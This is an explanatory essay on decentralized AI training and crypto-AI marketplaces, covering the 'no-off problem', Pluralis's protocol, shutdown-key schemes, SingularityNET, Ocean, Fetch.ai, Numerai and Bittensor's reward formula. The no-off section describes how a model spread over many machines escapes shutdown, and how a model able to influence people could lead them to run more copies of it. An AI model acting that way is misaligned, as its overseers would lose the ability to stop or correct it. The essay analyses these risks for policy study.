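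Large companies that train a model across several sites rely on the same technical advance as groups of strangers who train one over the internet. Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange updates constantly over very fast connections. Newer algorithms let them exchange updates far less often, in some cases by a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. This gives strangers a way to train a model without a large company, but it also gives large companies a way around the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one site, which will probably strengthen their lead.

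"Decentralized" training can mean that a company splits training across several data centers, or that a network pools machines from thousands of owners. A reassuring argument about the first can seem to cover the second. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* uses the word in the first sense. In the article, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call the policy fears overstated because only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power to train the most advanced models. That is a good reason not to worry much about companies distributing their training, but it is less reassuring about networks with thousands of owners, although another researcher in the article, Ege Erdil, considers it almost impossible to train a leading model that way.

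A network with many contributors can still depend on one server to combine their updates, or on one organization to assign the work and monitor the machines. A true peer-to-peer network depends on neither. Newcomers join without approval, other participants check their work, and if a machine fails, the rest reorganize and keep working. Kryś and colleagues found that no training system had become fully decentralized by mid-2025, though some builders had made it their goal, so the danger objection was then mainly a warning about systems that people were still trying to build.

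### Who gets the technology and who answers for it

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to be one of several ways advanced AI spreads, along with better algorithms and more efficient chips. Decentralized training would matter more if the companies that now publish their models stopped, because a network could train replacements. Such networks are especially well suited to post-training, the later stage in which developers build on a model's basic abilities, because it requires less communication between machines.

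They also see benefits. Cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few suppliers. Owners of private data, such as readings from a car's sensors, might allow training on it if they never had to hand it over. This could produce models that better fit local needs, and could also help countries cooperate on AI without sending data abroad.

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralization by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without it. They take no side on whether decentralization is good overall. By this standard, a network that trains a model weaker than those anyone can already download adds little danger. If decentralized AI stays well behind the leading models and defenses improve, governments may have no reason to intervene.

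Accountability is a problem even for weaker models. Someone harmed by a company's AI can sue the company, but Mafrur warns of a "liability vacuum" on decentralized platforms, where the people responsible may use pseudonyms and be hard to identify. The EU's AI Act includes duties such as monitoring a system after its release, and it is unclear who would perform them on a network without an operator. There may also be nobody to remove harmful models from a marketplace. Alethea AI, which makes AI characters that people can own as tokens, has a voting system for content, but Mafrur considers such methods experimental.

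The accountability gap may be smaller than it sounds. Fetch.ai and Ocean have legal entities that regulators can contact. Mafrur also cites a US court ruling against Ooki DAO, an organization behind a crypto trading platform, as a sign that joining a DAO may not protect people from liability. Courts might treat token holders as partners in an unregistered business. Victims could then sue them, but some might be small investors who had no real influence.

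### The no-off problem

Shutdownability is the ability to stop an AI system that turns out to be misaligned or that people are misusing. The owner of a closed model can turn it off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Kryś and colleagues point out that governments can still intervene, because running a large model for many users takes expensive chips, mostly in big data centers. A peer-to-peer network might remove that option by running the model on many smaller machines.

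*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes a decentralized network and acknowledges that this conflicts with regulating AI through computing power. The paper explains that governments can regulate AI this way because chips are easy to count and a few suppliers dominate the market, and it says that decentralized training "attacks this bottleneck directly". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that large training runs could also become harder for governments to detect within a decade.

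Lawmakers tend to assume that an AI system has an operator. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would require certain companies to be able to cut off a model's users and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the government could order them to do so and fine them up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill would cover entities that operate an AI system, offer it to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Bittensor's whole network would fall well short of that threshold at its early-2026 revenue, even if the law treated it as a single entity. Officials could change the definitions later, but they would still need to find someone able to carry out the order.

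One of the most detailed accounts of the problem comes from someone building decentralized AI, Alexander Long of Pluralis. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (July 2024), Long set out to create an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the big AI companies and left the implications for safety to later posts. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (December 2024) describes a network in which people contribute computing power and receive part ownership of the resulting model. Each participant holds only a piece of the model. Long believes that such rewards could attract far more computing power than any company has, as they did for Bitcoin.

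A few people can shut down a model in a data center by cutting the power, but a model on Long's network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all of it. Suppose the network divides a model into 20 pieces and keeps 10 copies of each on separate machines. If half of the machines disappear at random, the chance that a given piece loses all its copies is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the chance that the whole model survives is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)²⁰, or about 98%. If 90% of the machines disappear, the chance that the model survives falls to about 0.02%. In this example, a large majority of participants could shut the model down by leaving, provided they left before the others could make new copies, although Long writes that all participants would have to agree.

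The owners of a powerful model would be reluctant to leave because they would give up a lot of income. Outsiders would also have to turn down the chance to replace them. Long adds that a model able to influence people could lead them to run it on more machines, even if it were not conscious and had no goals of its own.

Long sees one possible way to stop a training run. If the network only spot-checks its participants' work, outsiders who thought the run was dangerous could join it and ruin the model with bad updates. They would lose their stakes, but a government might accept that loss. Better proofs of honest work would make the network more trustworthy, but they would also remove this option and might leave physically disrupting communications as the only one left. The method also works only during training, and saboteurs could use it just as easily.

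### Long's reply and its cost

Long calls the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of this approach, but concludes that decentralization would make advanced AI safer overall. For instance, if most students learned from AI tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies could shape what a generation believes. In Long's network, the training data would be public and many people would have a say in the design. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model by contributing computers. Companies would have less reason to race each other if pooling their computers produced the best models.

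The last argument works only if the strongest companies join or fall behind. Those that joined could bring whole data centers, and Long acknowledges that participants with more computing power would have more influence. Long also overstates the benefit of making the data and design public by claiming it would eliminate the risk of hidden dangerous behavior. A model can learn things its developers didn't expect, even when they chose every document in its training data.

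Long has a more concrete answer to proliferation, which is that the network should never let anyone have the full model, because people can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The business also depends on this restriction. If participants could copy the finished model, they could run it more cheaply in a data center, and ownership of the original would be worth little.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, developed a way to do this. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names, collecting a different piece each time. To prevent this, the network keeps changing the pieces so that only those from the same moment fit together. Say one piece ends with a table of numbers V and the next begins with a table U. The network picks a random invertible table T and replaces them with VT and T⁻¹U. Because

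VT × T⁻¹U = VU,

the model as a whole gives the same answers as before. But an old V no longer fits a new U.

In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, repairing a set of mismatched pieces took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a comparable model from scratch. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds slowed the model's responses by about 3%. The tests simulated a network on single machines, and the method assumes that most participants are honest, so it is unclear how well the method would work in practice.

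The same protection strengthens the danger objection in another respect. Long and colleagues admit that their method stops anyone from inspecting or disabling the model's parameters, which prevents some safety tests and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and publish the results. Monitoring could reveal a problem, but someone would still need a way to fix it. Users also could not keep their own copy in case the network closed or changed its terms.

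### Bostrom on openness

AI researchers had a similar argument about openness before anyone trained language models this way. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that even people working on AI safety disagreed about it, and that many had good reason to fear a concentration of power. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the arguments at length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished the control problem, which is how to build AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever controls AI uses it for the common good. These are close to what alignment and governance mean here.

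Publishing research and code helps with the political problem in one way, since a small group is less likely to seize the benefits of AI if many others have similar systems. But it also makes the race between developers closer, which hurts efforts to solve the control problem. Suppose the leading developer needs six more months to make a working system safe. It can wait without losing its lead if the nearest rival is two years behind. But if ten rivals are a few weeks behind, at least one will probably skip the safety work and overtake it. The same pressure applies to any safety measure that makes an AI slower or less capable.

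Bostrom also doubts that a large number of AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among Homo sapiens did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. If developers build their AIs from the same published code, the AIs may all have the same flaw. A single collectively trained model would raise the same concern if much of the world came to depend on it.

Openness and decentralization are different. A company can publish everything it does, while Long's network would hide its finished model even from its owners. Bostrom's warning about races applies to a decentralized project only if the project gives more people AI close to the leading edge. He also considers openness about safety methods clearly good. Developers get plenty of feedback on whether their AI is capable but less on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety. Outsiders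 may notice what they miss. A decentralized project or a company that published its safety tests would have this advantage.

### An off-switch or no controller

If a foundation holds keys that can halt a network, it can stop a model that becomes dangerous. But a government can also order the foundation to use the keys, a thief can steal them, and the promise that nobody controls the network is false. Destroying the keys would keep that promise, but the foundation could then no longer halt the network. A shutdown order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 would no longer work, whether or not the order was justified.

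A project can still have both problems at once, because its founders may control some parts of it but not others. For example, they might be able to change the rewards and block a critic, but not recall a harmful model that participants have already downloaded.

The trade-off could be softened by giving key holders the power to stop the network but not to direct it. They could not use the model to spy on customers, though they could still threaten to shut it down. The network could also require several signatures, as in Buterin's proposal for a worldwide pause. If any *k* of *n* key holders can stop the network, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can prevent a shutdown by refusing to sign. With nine holders, two who were bribed could close a useful service if the threshold were two, or keep a dangerous one running if it were eight. With a threshold of five, either would take five bribes.

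That seems a sensible compromise, but it puts five people in control, so it would still fail Allen and colleagues' strict test of decentralization. A project that adopted it could honestly claim that no single person is in charge, which is less than many of the projects promise.

### What the model tries to do

Even a perfect balance between these risks would leave the alignment problem unsolved. A model that deceives people when it runs on a company's servers will still deceive them when it is copied to computers owned by many different people, because it will respond to the same input in the same way. To change its behavior, someone has to change its training, instructions or safeguards.

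Decentralization can change who makes those choices, and the result could be better or worse. Long expects part owners to favor the most useful models at the lowest cost, because those earn the most. Long's July 2024 post lists early products that could attract people to a network, including add-ons that change the safety settings chosen by a model's original designers. Some of these changes might be improvements, but nothing built into a network that lets anyone make them favors the improvements.

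Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET thinks the design of the network can do more for safety. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*, a summary of one of his talks, contrasts decentralized AI that has "diversity of values" in its architecture with AI that relies on safety fixes added later. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he says that surviving the arrival of human-level AI would probably be wonderful for humanity but is by no means guaranteed.

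Including many people's values in a network's rules does not by itself make a model act on them. The participants would have to turn their disagreements into training data or feedback and test whether the model had learned what they wanted. Decentralization might supply better judges, but it would count as an alignment method only with evidence that it produces better-behaved models.

### Five questions that divide the two sides

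Advocates of decentralization and their critics disagree partly about values, such as whether a bad government is worse than an AI that no one can stop. They also disagree about what these projects do in practice, and on that they have ten years of experience to consult.

1. **Users:** Do people rely on these networks for AI they would otherwise get from a company? Advocates expect them to become a real alternative. Critics suspect that most of the activity is trading in tokens, in which case the networks take little power away from anyone.

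2. **Incentives:** Do the rewards go to work that is useful and honest? Advocates say that tokens can direct effort toward good ends. Critics expect participants to find easier ways to earn them.

3. **Control:** Who can change the rules, move the money or halt the network? If it is a handful of insiders, the illusion objection is right. If it is nobody, the danger objection becomes more serious.

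4. **Capability:** How close do the models come to the best ones from large companies? A weak model adds little danger, but it also does little to break up a monopoly.

5. **Safety work:** Have the projects tested their models for dangerous behavior, published the results and fixed what they found? Advocates often treat safety as a product of the network's design. Critics want to see work aimed at how the models behave.

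## Whether the AI marketplaces found users

SingularityNET, Ocean Protocol and Fetch.ai raised money to build markets for AI services, data and software agents. The best evidence that people use these markets is payment from someone who wanted the service. Counts of registered services and partnerships are easier to find but are weaker evidence, because a listing only shows what developers hope to sell and a partnership may never get past a trial. Token prices are the weakest evidence, because they can rise for reasons unrelated to use. Studies cited by Mafrur found that gains in AI tokens peaked above 41% within two weeks of the launch of ChatGPT, which came from the kind of company these projects wanted to replace. The projects' own services are very unlikely to have improved that much in two weeks.

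### What SingularityNET built

SingularityNET's $36 million token sale in December 2017 took 66 seconds, according to finews.asia. The project had promised AI agents "from day one", but it still had to build most of the market. An early version ran on Kovan, a test network for Ethereum software. A year after the sale, the project had published version 0.1.3 of its daemon, the program that connects a developer's AI service to the market. It also put its contracts on the main Ethereum network, where transactions involve real money. SingularityNET lists three generations of these contracts.

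Five years after the sale, SingularityNET's platform was still in beta. In *Quick Insights*, an early-2023 review for the crypto-data firm Nansen, Leow wrote that it had "no functional product". That seems too harsh, since the payment system existed and developers had listed services on the platform. Development has also continued, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded an update to the daemon's code on March 1, 2026. SingularityNET delivered a marketplace, but more slowly than it had promised.

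### One service call from request to payment

Suppose a buyer wants to translate some documents, and a developer on SingularityNET charges 0.1 tokens for each. The buyer puts 10 tokens into the Multi-Party Escrow, a smart contract that holds buyers' money, and uses them to open a payment channel, which sets them aside for that developer. The buyer and developer keep a running total of what the buyer owes, and the developer collects it later in a single payment.

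| Step | What happens | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer looks up the service in the Registry, a contract that lists what developers offer. | On-chain |
| 2 | The buyer deposits 10 tokens and opens a channel to the developer. | On-chain |
| 3 | The buyer's software signs a promise to pay 0.1 tokens and sends it with the first document. | Buyer's computer |
| 4 | The daemon checks the signature and whether the channel holds enough money. | Developer's server |
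| 5 | The daemon passes the document to the AI program and returns the translation. | Developer's server |
| 6 | The buyer sends more documents, each with a new promise that states the total owed so far. | Both computers |
| 7 | The developer submits the latest promise and collects the money. | On-chain |

After 30 documents, the latest promise is for 3 tokens. The developer collects them in one transaction, leaving 7 in the channel. Collecting them also advances a counter, so the developer cannot reuse an old promise. The blockchain therefore records a deposit and a withdrawal but none of the 30 translations.

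The AI program needs no connection to the blockchain. SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* (2018) describes the daemon as an adapter for a service that is otherwise "SingularityNET-unaware". A developer could put the daemon in front of an existing translation program and start charging tokens for its use. The daemon keeps the running total of charges in the server's memory or in etcd, a standard database. According to SingularityNET's *etcd Payment Channel Storage* (2020), the database settings apply only "when the block chain is enabled", which implies that a developer can also run the daemon with the blockchain switched off.

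The escrow gives the buyer only limited protection, because a smart contract cannot inspect the work. The buyer sends the promise of payment with the request, so a dishonest developer could collect the 0.1 tokens and send nothing back. The buyer would probably notice and stop, so the loss on a cheap service would be small. A buyer who did not speak the target language might keep paying for bad translations much longer.

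Payment channels improved on SingularityNET's earlier design, which required a buyer to create and fund a separate "Job" contract before using a service, according to an older version of the daemon's instructions. Channels move still more of the activity off-chain and settle many calls at once, which saves on fees and avoids waiting for the blockchain on each call.

The example helps explain Mafrur's conclusion that many AI-token platforms copy the structure of ordinary AI services and add token payments and governance. If you removed steps 1, 2 and 7 and charged a credit card instead, the buyer would get the same translation from the same server. The blockchain does change who runs the market. A company such as Amazon can delist a seller or withhold the proceeds, but here a contract keeps the list and holds the money. That could matter a great deal to a developer the big platforms have banned,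 but most people buying translations don't have that problem.

### How much paid use SingularityNET has had

Mafrur describes SingularityNET's adoption as "gradual yet steadily expanding", with applications in medical research, translation, robotics and finance, but also judges that SingularityNET and Ocean have gained limited traction and that their transaction volumes "remain modest". Both could be true, since a market can grow steadily for years and still be small. Mafrur supports neither description with a number of paid calls or a sum of money.

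SingularityNET should be able to supply usage figures. Its product description on SoftwareOne, a software marketplace, lists "tracking successful API calls" among the platform's functions. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Most services offer a few free calls before the user has to pay, so the project could publish how many people tried each service and how many went on to buy. If many tried but few paid, the likely problem would be the price or the payment system, whereas low numbers of trials would probably mean that the services were unappealing or unknown.

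Outsiders could estimate sales from the blockchain by adding up what developers have withdrawn from the escrow contract. This total would be much better evidence of use than a count of registered services, but it would miss free calls and include any purchases developers made from themselves to look popular. It would also lag behind use, because developers can wait weeks to withdraw their payments.

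SingularityNET's founders expected an economy of AI programs buying from each other, which would require programs to find and understand services without human help. The AI-assisted profile in API Evangelist's *SingularityNET* found that people can read the platform's documentation, but that it offers "little a machine or agent can consume without scraping". Developers can still connect two programs by hand, as software companies already do, but this falls well short of an economy that AI programs run among themselves.

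### Ocean Protocol's data market

According to Leow, Ocean raised about $31 million in four rounds in 2018 and 2019. The largest round, held before the network launched, brought in $18.6 million. Leow dates it to November 2018, but it is probably the €16 million sale that CoinDesk dated to March of that year. The earliest backers paid about 9 cents per token, and their investment was worth around 20 times as much at the token's peak.

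Ocean later built much of what it had described. Version 2 introduced Compute-to-Data, and version 3 added the dataset tokens and a marketplace called Ocean Market. Version 4 let publishers record their claim to a dataset as an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token.

Leow nonetheless saw no "visible product-market fit and growth" after nearly six years, meaning no sign that Ocean had found something many customers wanted. Leow thought Ocean had developed its product so slowly that other data-sharing technologies took its market. Mafrur is more positive in one passage, which mentions growing interest from healthcare, carmakers and large companies. That interest is a reasonable sign that private data is the right thing to sell, but Mafrur does not say how much data they bought.

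A large stake on an Ocean dataset could look like demand even if nobody had bought the data. Token holders could stake OCEAN on datasets they considered valuable and earn rewards for it, which was meant to help buyers find good data. But holders had a reason to stake wherever the rewards were highest, and Mafrur warns that early or coordinated participants could manipulate the system.

Sales of the datasets' own tokens are also an unreliable measure of use, because where a formula sets the price, someone may buy a token to resell it at a profit and never open the data. A better measure would count how often people exchanged these tokens for a download or a computing job, excluding publishers who bought their own data. Leow gives no such count, so Ocean's products are much better documented than its sales.

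### Fetch.ai's agents

Fetch.ai started in 2017 and sold its token in February 2019 through Binance, a large crypto exchange. One intended use was charging electric cars. A car's software agent might look for an available charging station, agree on a price and pay. Mafrur lists parking, supply chains and automated trading among the other intended uses.

The software's bottom layer is a blockchain with smart contracts and machine-learning tools, its middle layer is a search system, and its top layer is made up of agents, to which developers can add "skills". As on SingularityNET, the agents run off-chain and use the blockchain mainly to settle payments and check identities.

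Fetch.ai also attracted well-known partners. Leow names the manufacturers Bosch and Festo, the drug company Pfizer, and GE Healthcare. Leow thought the founders had the technical background to succeed, but concluded that after almost six years the team had "yet to deliver a killer application". A partner like Bosch gives a young project credibility and engineering help, but a list of partners does not show whether their agents ever bought anything.

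Fetch.ai's token, FET, still rose 600% in the year to late 2023, reaching a market value of more than $500 million, Fernau reported in *There's Actual Substance Behind the AI-Crypto Mashup* for the crypto news site The Defiant. Traders were betting that agents would become important. Even if they are right, a busy market for agents might need very little FET because, as Wu observed, most agents pay in stablecoins.

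Mafrur writes that Fetch.ai has an active developer community and increasing adoption, which supports the view that people are building with its tools. Better evidence of use would be the number of deals agents made for owners who had no connection to the project, and what those owners paid. These figures can't be inferred from the partnerships or the token's price.

### The study of 891 tokens

Other kinds of crypto projects have also had trouble turning token buyers into customers. Mafrur cites a 2021 working paper, *Measuring Utility and Speculation in Blockchain Tokens* by Silberholz and D. A. Wu, which analyzed 891 tokens on Ethereum. It found that the average use of tokens for the services they were created for, such as file storage, had fallen by 90% since 2017. Speculation increased over the same period, especially once decentralized finance let traders borrow to make larger bets.

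The 90% fall is in an average that covers tokens for many purposes, so it is weak evidence about any particular AI project. The average could have fallen because customers tried the older tokens' services and left, or because hundreds of new tokens arrived that nobody used.

The paper dates from 2021, so it also doesn't cover what happened after ChatGPT made AI tokens popular. Academic review took a long time, and a co-author's 2023 CV from the University of Michigan lists the paper as under revision at *Management Science*.

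Payment channels also make it harder to measure use from blockchain transactions. The 30 translations in the example above would show up as one deposit and one withdrawal. If a project moved its customers from single payments to channels, its recorded use would drop even though its business was unchanged. *Does what happens on-chain stays on-chain?*, by Benedetti and Rodríguez-Garnica, tries to improve on such measures by tracking token usage separately from the supply pressure that tokens put on crypto exchanges.

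The study therefore makes weak demand for the AI marketplaces less surprising, but it cannot replace sales figures from the marketplaces themselves.

### Free rivals, high costs and speculation

The simplest explanation for weak demand is that buyers could get similar services and data elsewhere, often for free. Mafrur notes that many services and datasets on SingularityNET and Ocean differ little from those on Hugging Face, which hosts free AI models, or Kaggle, which hosts free datasets. Large cloud companies also let customers try their AI services for free and provide support when something breaks.

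New marketplaces also struggle to get started because developers don't want to list services where there are no customers, and customers don't come until there are good services. Token sales might have solved this by paying for early services and attracting a crowd. They did attract a crowd, but many of the people in it wanted the token's price to rise and had no need for AI services.

Price is another possible reason. Mafrur expects decentralized AI services to cost considerably more in some cases, because they have extra overheads and lack the scale of a large cloud company. Holden and Malani (2019) point out in *The ICO Paradox* that funding a firm through token sales also raises prices. A firm that sells tokens before it has a product gives them value by requiring customers to pay with them. This payment system costs money to run, which makes the product more expensive and harder to sell.

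Tokens also take effort. A new customer has to set up a wallet, buy tokens, move them to the right place and pay a fee to open a channel. Suppose this costs *F* altogether, and each call costs *p*. For a customer who makes *n* calls, the average cost is

p + F/n

If a call costs 2 cents and setup costs $5, a customer pays $5.02 for a single call but an average of 2.5 cents per call for a thousand. The system suits heavy users, but most people try a service before using it heavily. Free trial calls reduce this problem, at least during the trial.

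Paying with a volatile token adds a risk that credit cards don't have. Developers on SingularityNET could set a fixed price in tokens, so if the token tripled in value, the price in dollars tripled too until the developer changed it. That would benefit the token's investors but give customers a reason to look for a cheaper service.

Speculation may do more than raise prices. *A Theory of Speculation in Community Assets* (Mei and Sockin, 2023) models a platform where people can use a token or hold it hoping to profit. The platform becomes more useful as more people use it, but nobody knows at first how good it will be. Using it takes some effort, which speculators avoid.

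In the model, people use the platform only if

expected benefit of use / uncertainty of that benefit > expected profit from speculating / risk of speculating

For example, if the expected benefit is 4 and its uncertainty is 10, their ratio is 0.4. If speculating offers a ratio of 0.5, nobody uses the platform. Nobody then learns how good it is, so even an excellent service can stay unused. Mei and Sockin compare this with a babysitting cooperative in Washington, whose members paid each other in coupons. Parents began to hoard the coupons, and the exchange of babysitting stalled.

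They also find that staking rewards can make matters worse by paying people to hold tokens they aren't using. SingularityNET, Ocean and Fetch.ai have all offered staking. Creating more tokens can help a young platform because it makes hoarding less profitable.

The model shows how speculation could leave a marketplace without users, but it isn't evidence that this happened here. A customer who needs a translation can buy a few tokens, spend them right away, and still speculate with other money. Other economists have argued that tradable tokens speed up early adoption by giving people a reason to join. Speculation seems more likely to have distracted the projects and their communities than to have driven away customers who badly wanted the product.

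The more convincing explanation is that the marketplaces lacked a distinctive product. People put up with awkward payment systems when they can't get something any other way. Ocean's Compute-to-Data is the best counterexample among the three projects, because it gives access to private data, such as a hospital's records, that isn't free on Kaggle. But the hospital still has to trust the system, and the buyer has to trust data it cannot see. Mafrur expects adoption of such features to take time and education.

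### What supporters reply

Investors and founders in the field mostly answer that it is still early. In autumn 2025, Leo Zhao of the crypto exchange MEXC's investment arm told DL News, in *Why aren't AI crypto projects surging despite bullish market signals*, that the groundwork could prove decisive in the next boom. This is plausible for new networks but less persuasive for SingularityNET, which had by then been at work for almost eight years, a period in which ChatGPT launched and became widely used.

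Another reply is that the real opportunity is in computing power. Jake Brukhman of the investment firm CoinFund argued to Fernau in 2023 that a lack of chips was holding up everything on OpenAI's roadmap, and that crypto networks could give ordinary researchers access to more chips. If so, that is a reason to build networks that rent out chips, but not a reason for anyone to buy a translation on SingularityNET.

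Some founders are more critical. Maxim Legg, who runs the dataset company Pangea, told DL News that some crypto projects use AI mainly as branding, while the serious ones don't yet offer good enough service. Kony Kwong of the infrastructure company GAIB said that most promises about AI agents and memecoins had fallen short of the hype. Both have an interest in setting their own companies apart, but they also depend on the market they are criticizing.

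Varun Mathur, the co-founder of a peer-to-peer AI network called Hyperspace, told Fernau that 99% of decentralized AI would happen without a token, much as people share files on BitTorrent. Tokens would be for the remaining 1%, where someone wants to earn money by providing a better service. On this view, weak demand for the marketplaces is evidence against their business model but not much evidence against decentralized AI in general.

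### Numerai and a buyer who needs the work

Numerai, founded in December 2015, avoided having to attract buyers and sellers at the same time by being its own customer. Its hedge fund uses data scientists' stock predictions to invest clients' money, and the clients don't have to own or understand crypto tokens. Because Numerai uses the predictions to make money from investing, good ones are useful to it even when interest in crypto is low.

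A data scientist who trusts a model can stake NMR on its predictions. If they turn out well, the stake earns more NMR. If they turn out badly, Numerai destroys part of the stake. In simplified form,

payout = stake × score

where the score is positive for good predictions and negative for bad ones. A stake of 100 tokens with a score of 3% earns 3 tokens, and with a score of −3% it loses 3.

The possibility of loss matters because without it people could profit from random guesses. Suppose someone submits 100 random models, and by luck half of them score 5% and half score −5%. If Numerai paid the winners based on 10 tokens per model and ignored the losers, that person would earn 25 tokens for no skill. With 10 tokens staked on each model, they would also lose 25 tokens and end up with no profit. Staking also encourages people to be honest about overfitting, which happens when a model matches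 past data closely but fails on new data. The scientist often understands this risk better than Numerai does, and has a reason to stake less when it is high.

Numerai's method works because stock market results eventually show which predictions were right. SingularityNET has no comparable check for a translation or a medical analysis, so somebody has to judge the result. Numerai's method is therefore hard to copy for most of what people want from AI. Even in finance, a model can score well for a while by luck.

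Numerai also used its token differently from the start. According to Leow, it held no token sale and gave 1 million NMR to its active users. Staking is part of the service in Numerai's contest, whereas staking on the marketplaces mostly rewarded people for holding tokens. NMR still trades on exchanges, so its price reflects speculation too. The fund's returns to clients after fees, compared with those of similar funds, are a better test of the predictions.

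The design doesn't strictly need a crypto token, because a deposit in dollars would discourage random guesses just as well. A token does make it easier to collect small stakes from people in many countries and to pay them. Mafrur notes that participants need advanced technical knowledge, which makes the contest less open than it first appears.

Outsiders build the models, but Numerai still sets the contest's rules, decides how to use the predictions and invests the money. In 2019 it also cut the maximum supply of NMR from 21 million to 11 million. If Numerai closed the fund, the data scientists would keep their models and tokens but lose the customer for their predictions.

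## Whether Bittensor's rewards pay for good work

Most work on Bittensor, such as summarizing documents, has no outside check like the stock prices that Numerai relies on, so rewards depend on the validators' scores. The network needs a way to set how much each validator's scores count, because a validator may be careless, biased or secretly in business with one of the miners.

Bittensor calculates rewards with a formula called Yuma Consensus, which its blockchain runs for each subnet. The formula differs from the one in the 2020 whitepaper but keeps the main idea of weighting each validator's scores by its stake.

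### How Yuma Consensus sets pay

A subnet's owner, usually whoever created it, chooses the task and tells validators how to test the miners. The validators run the tests on their own computers and send their scores to the blockchain, which rescales them so that each validator's scores add up to 1. By default, the network pays everyone every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a page in the network's official documentation, gives the calculation. Let Wᵢⱼ be the score that validator *i* gives miner *j*, and let Sᵢ be that validator's share of the stake. The blockchain starts by finding a benchmark Cⱼ for each miner:

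Cⱼ = the largest *w* for which the validators with Wᵢⱼ ≥ *w* hold at least κ of the stake

The threshold κ is 0.5 unless someone changes it, so the benchmark is a median in which each validator counts according to its stake. The blockchain then cuts any score above the benchmark down to it, a step called clipping:

W′ᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ)

Clipping stops a minority from raising a miner's pay by praising it extravagantly. Scores below the benchmark stay as they are. Finally, the blockchain adds up each miner's clipped scores, weighted by stake, and gives the miner its share of the total:

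Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ W′ᵢⱼ

Mⱼ = Rⱼ / Σₖ Rₖ

Here Mⱼ is the fraction of the miners' pay that goes to miner *j*.

Validators earn through what Bittensor calls bonds. A validator's new bond with a miner is the part of that miner's total Rⱼ that came from the validator:

ΔBᵢⱼ = Sᵢ W′ᵢⱼ / Rⱼ

The network averages these bonds over time. By default each new value counts for 10% and the old average for 90%, so validators who recognize a good miner early keep an advantage for a while. A validator's share of the validators' pay is then

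Vᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Mⱼ

where Bᵢⱼ is the averaged bond. The formula for ΔBᵢⱼ uses the default setting, under which the clipped part of a score earns its validator nothing. Subnets can choose a milder penalty.

The standard split gives 41% of a subnet's emissions to miners, 41% to validators and the people who stake with them, and 18% to the owner. It was the only split available until October 2026, when owners became able to change it, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*. Miners must still get at least 33%, while validators can get at most 50% and owners at most 33%.

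A subnet keeps paying even when nobody has judged any work. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, if there are no valid scores, the blockchain divides the money according to stake.

### A worked example

Suppose a subnet has two miners and three validators. Validator A thinks miner 1 does far better work, while B and C think the opposite.

| Validator | Stake | Score for miner 1 | Score for miner 2 | Score for miner 2 after clipping |
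|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 25% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 15% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Without clipping, miner 1 would get 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.62, or 62% of the miners' pay. Miner 2 would get the other 38%.

The blockchain lowers any score that is above the highest score supported by at least half of the stake. For miner 1 this limit is 0.9, because A alone holds 60%. For miner 2 it is 0.1, because the two validators who gave it 0.8 hold 40% between them. Miner 1's total stays at 0.62, and miner 2's falls to 0.1. Miner 1 now gets 0.62 / 0.72, or about 86%.

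If the stakes are instead 40%, 35% and 25% and the scores stay the same, B and C together hold 60%, so the benchmark is 0.2 for miner 1 and 0.8 for miner 2. The totals become 0.2 and 0.52, and miner 1 gets about 28%.

The miners did the same work in both cases, and the validators had the same opinions of it. Only the distribution of tokens changed. The formula measures how much of the stake agrees, not whether the majority is right. If miner 2 did better work, the network paid the worse miner about six times as much in the first case.

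The validators' own pay follows the same pattern. Once the bonds have settled in the first case, A collects 83% of the validators' pay with 60% of the stake, while B collects about 10% with 25%. If B copied A's scores, its share would rise to about 28%, whether or not A was right.

### What the formula guarantees

A more theoretical documentation page with the same name, Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, presents the formula as protection against a minority of validators who collude to overpay their own miners. Bittensor's designers do not claim that the formula can recognize the truth. Like the whitepaper's defense against cabals, this protection works only if honest validators hold most of the stake, and even then it has limits.

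The page describes simulations of networks with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. Honest validators scored miners by the value of their work, while the colluding group could give its own miners any score. The simulations measured how much of the useful work the honest side had to produce to keep its share of the stake.

The share of useful work that the honest side needed to produce depended on how much validators' scores normally varied. If honest validators held 60% of the stake and everyone on the same side gave the same scores, the honest side needed to produce 60% of the useful work. If scores typically varied by 40% of their average, it needed to produce 73%, because favoritism is easier to hide among honest disagreements.

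The documentation therefore warns of a "40% stake + 30% utility attack", in which a group with 40% of the stake that does at least 30% of the useful work can gradually gain a majority. By comparison, an attacker on Bitcoin needs more than half of the network's computing power. Scores on real subnets typically vary by 20–40%, so the warning applies under ordinary conditions. It also implies that the formula is weakest where judgments are most subjective, as with writing or images.

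### Who held the stake

The majority of the stake decides what counts as good work, so it matters how many people hold it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined all 64 subnets then active, using 6.66 million daily records covering 121,567 wallets from March 20, 2023 to February 12, 2025.

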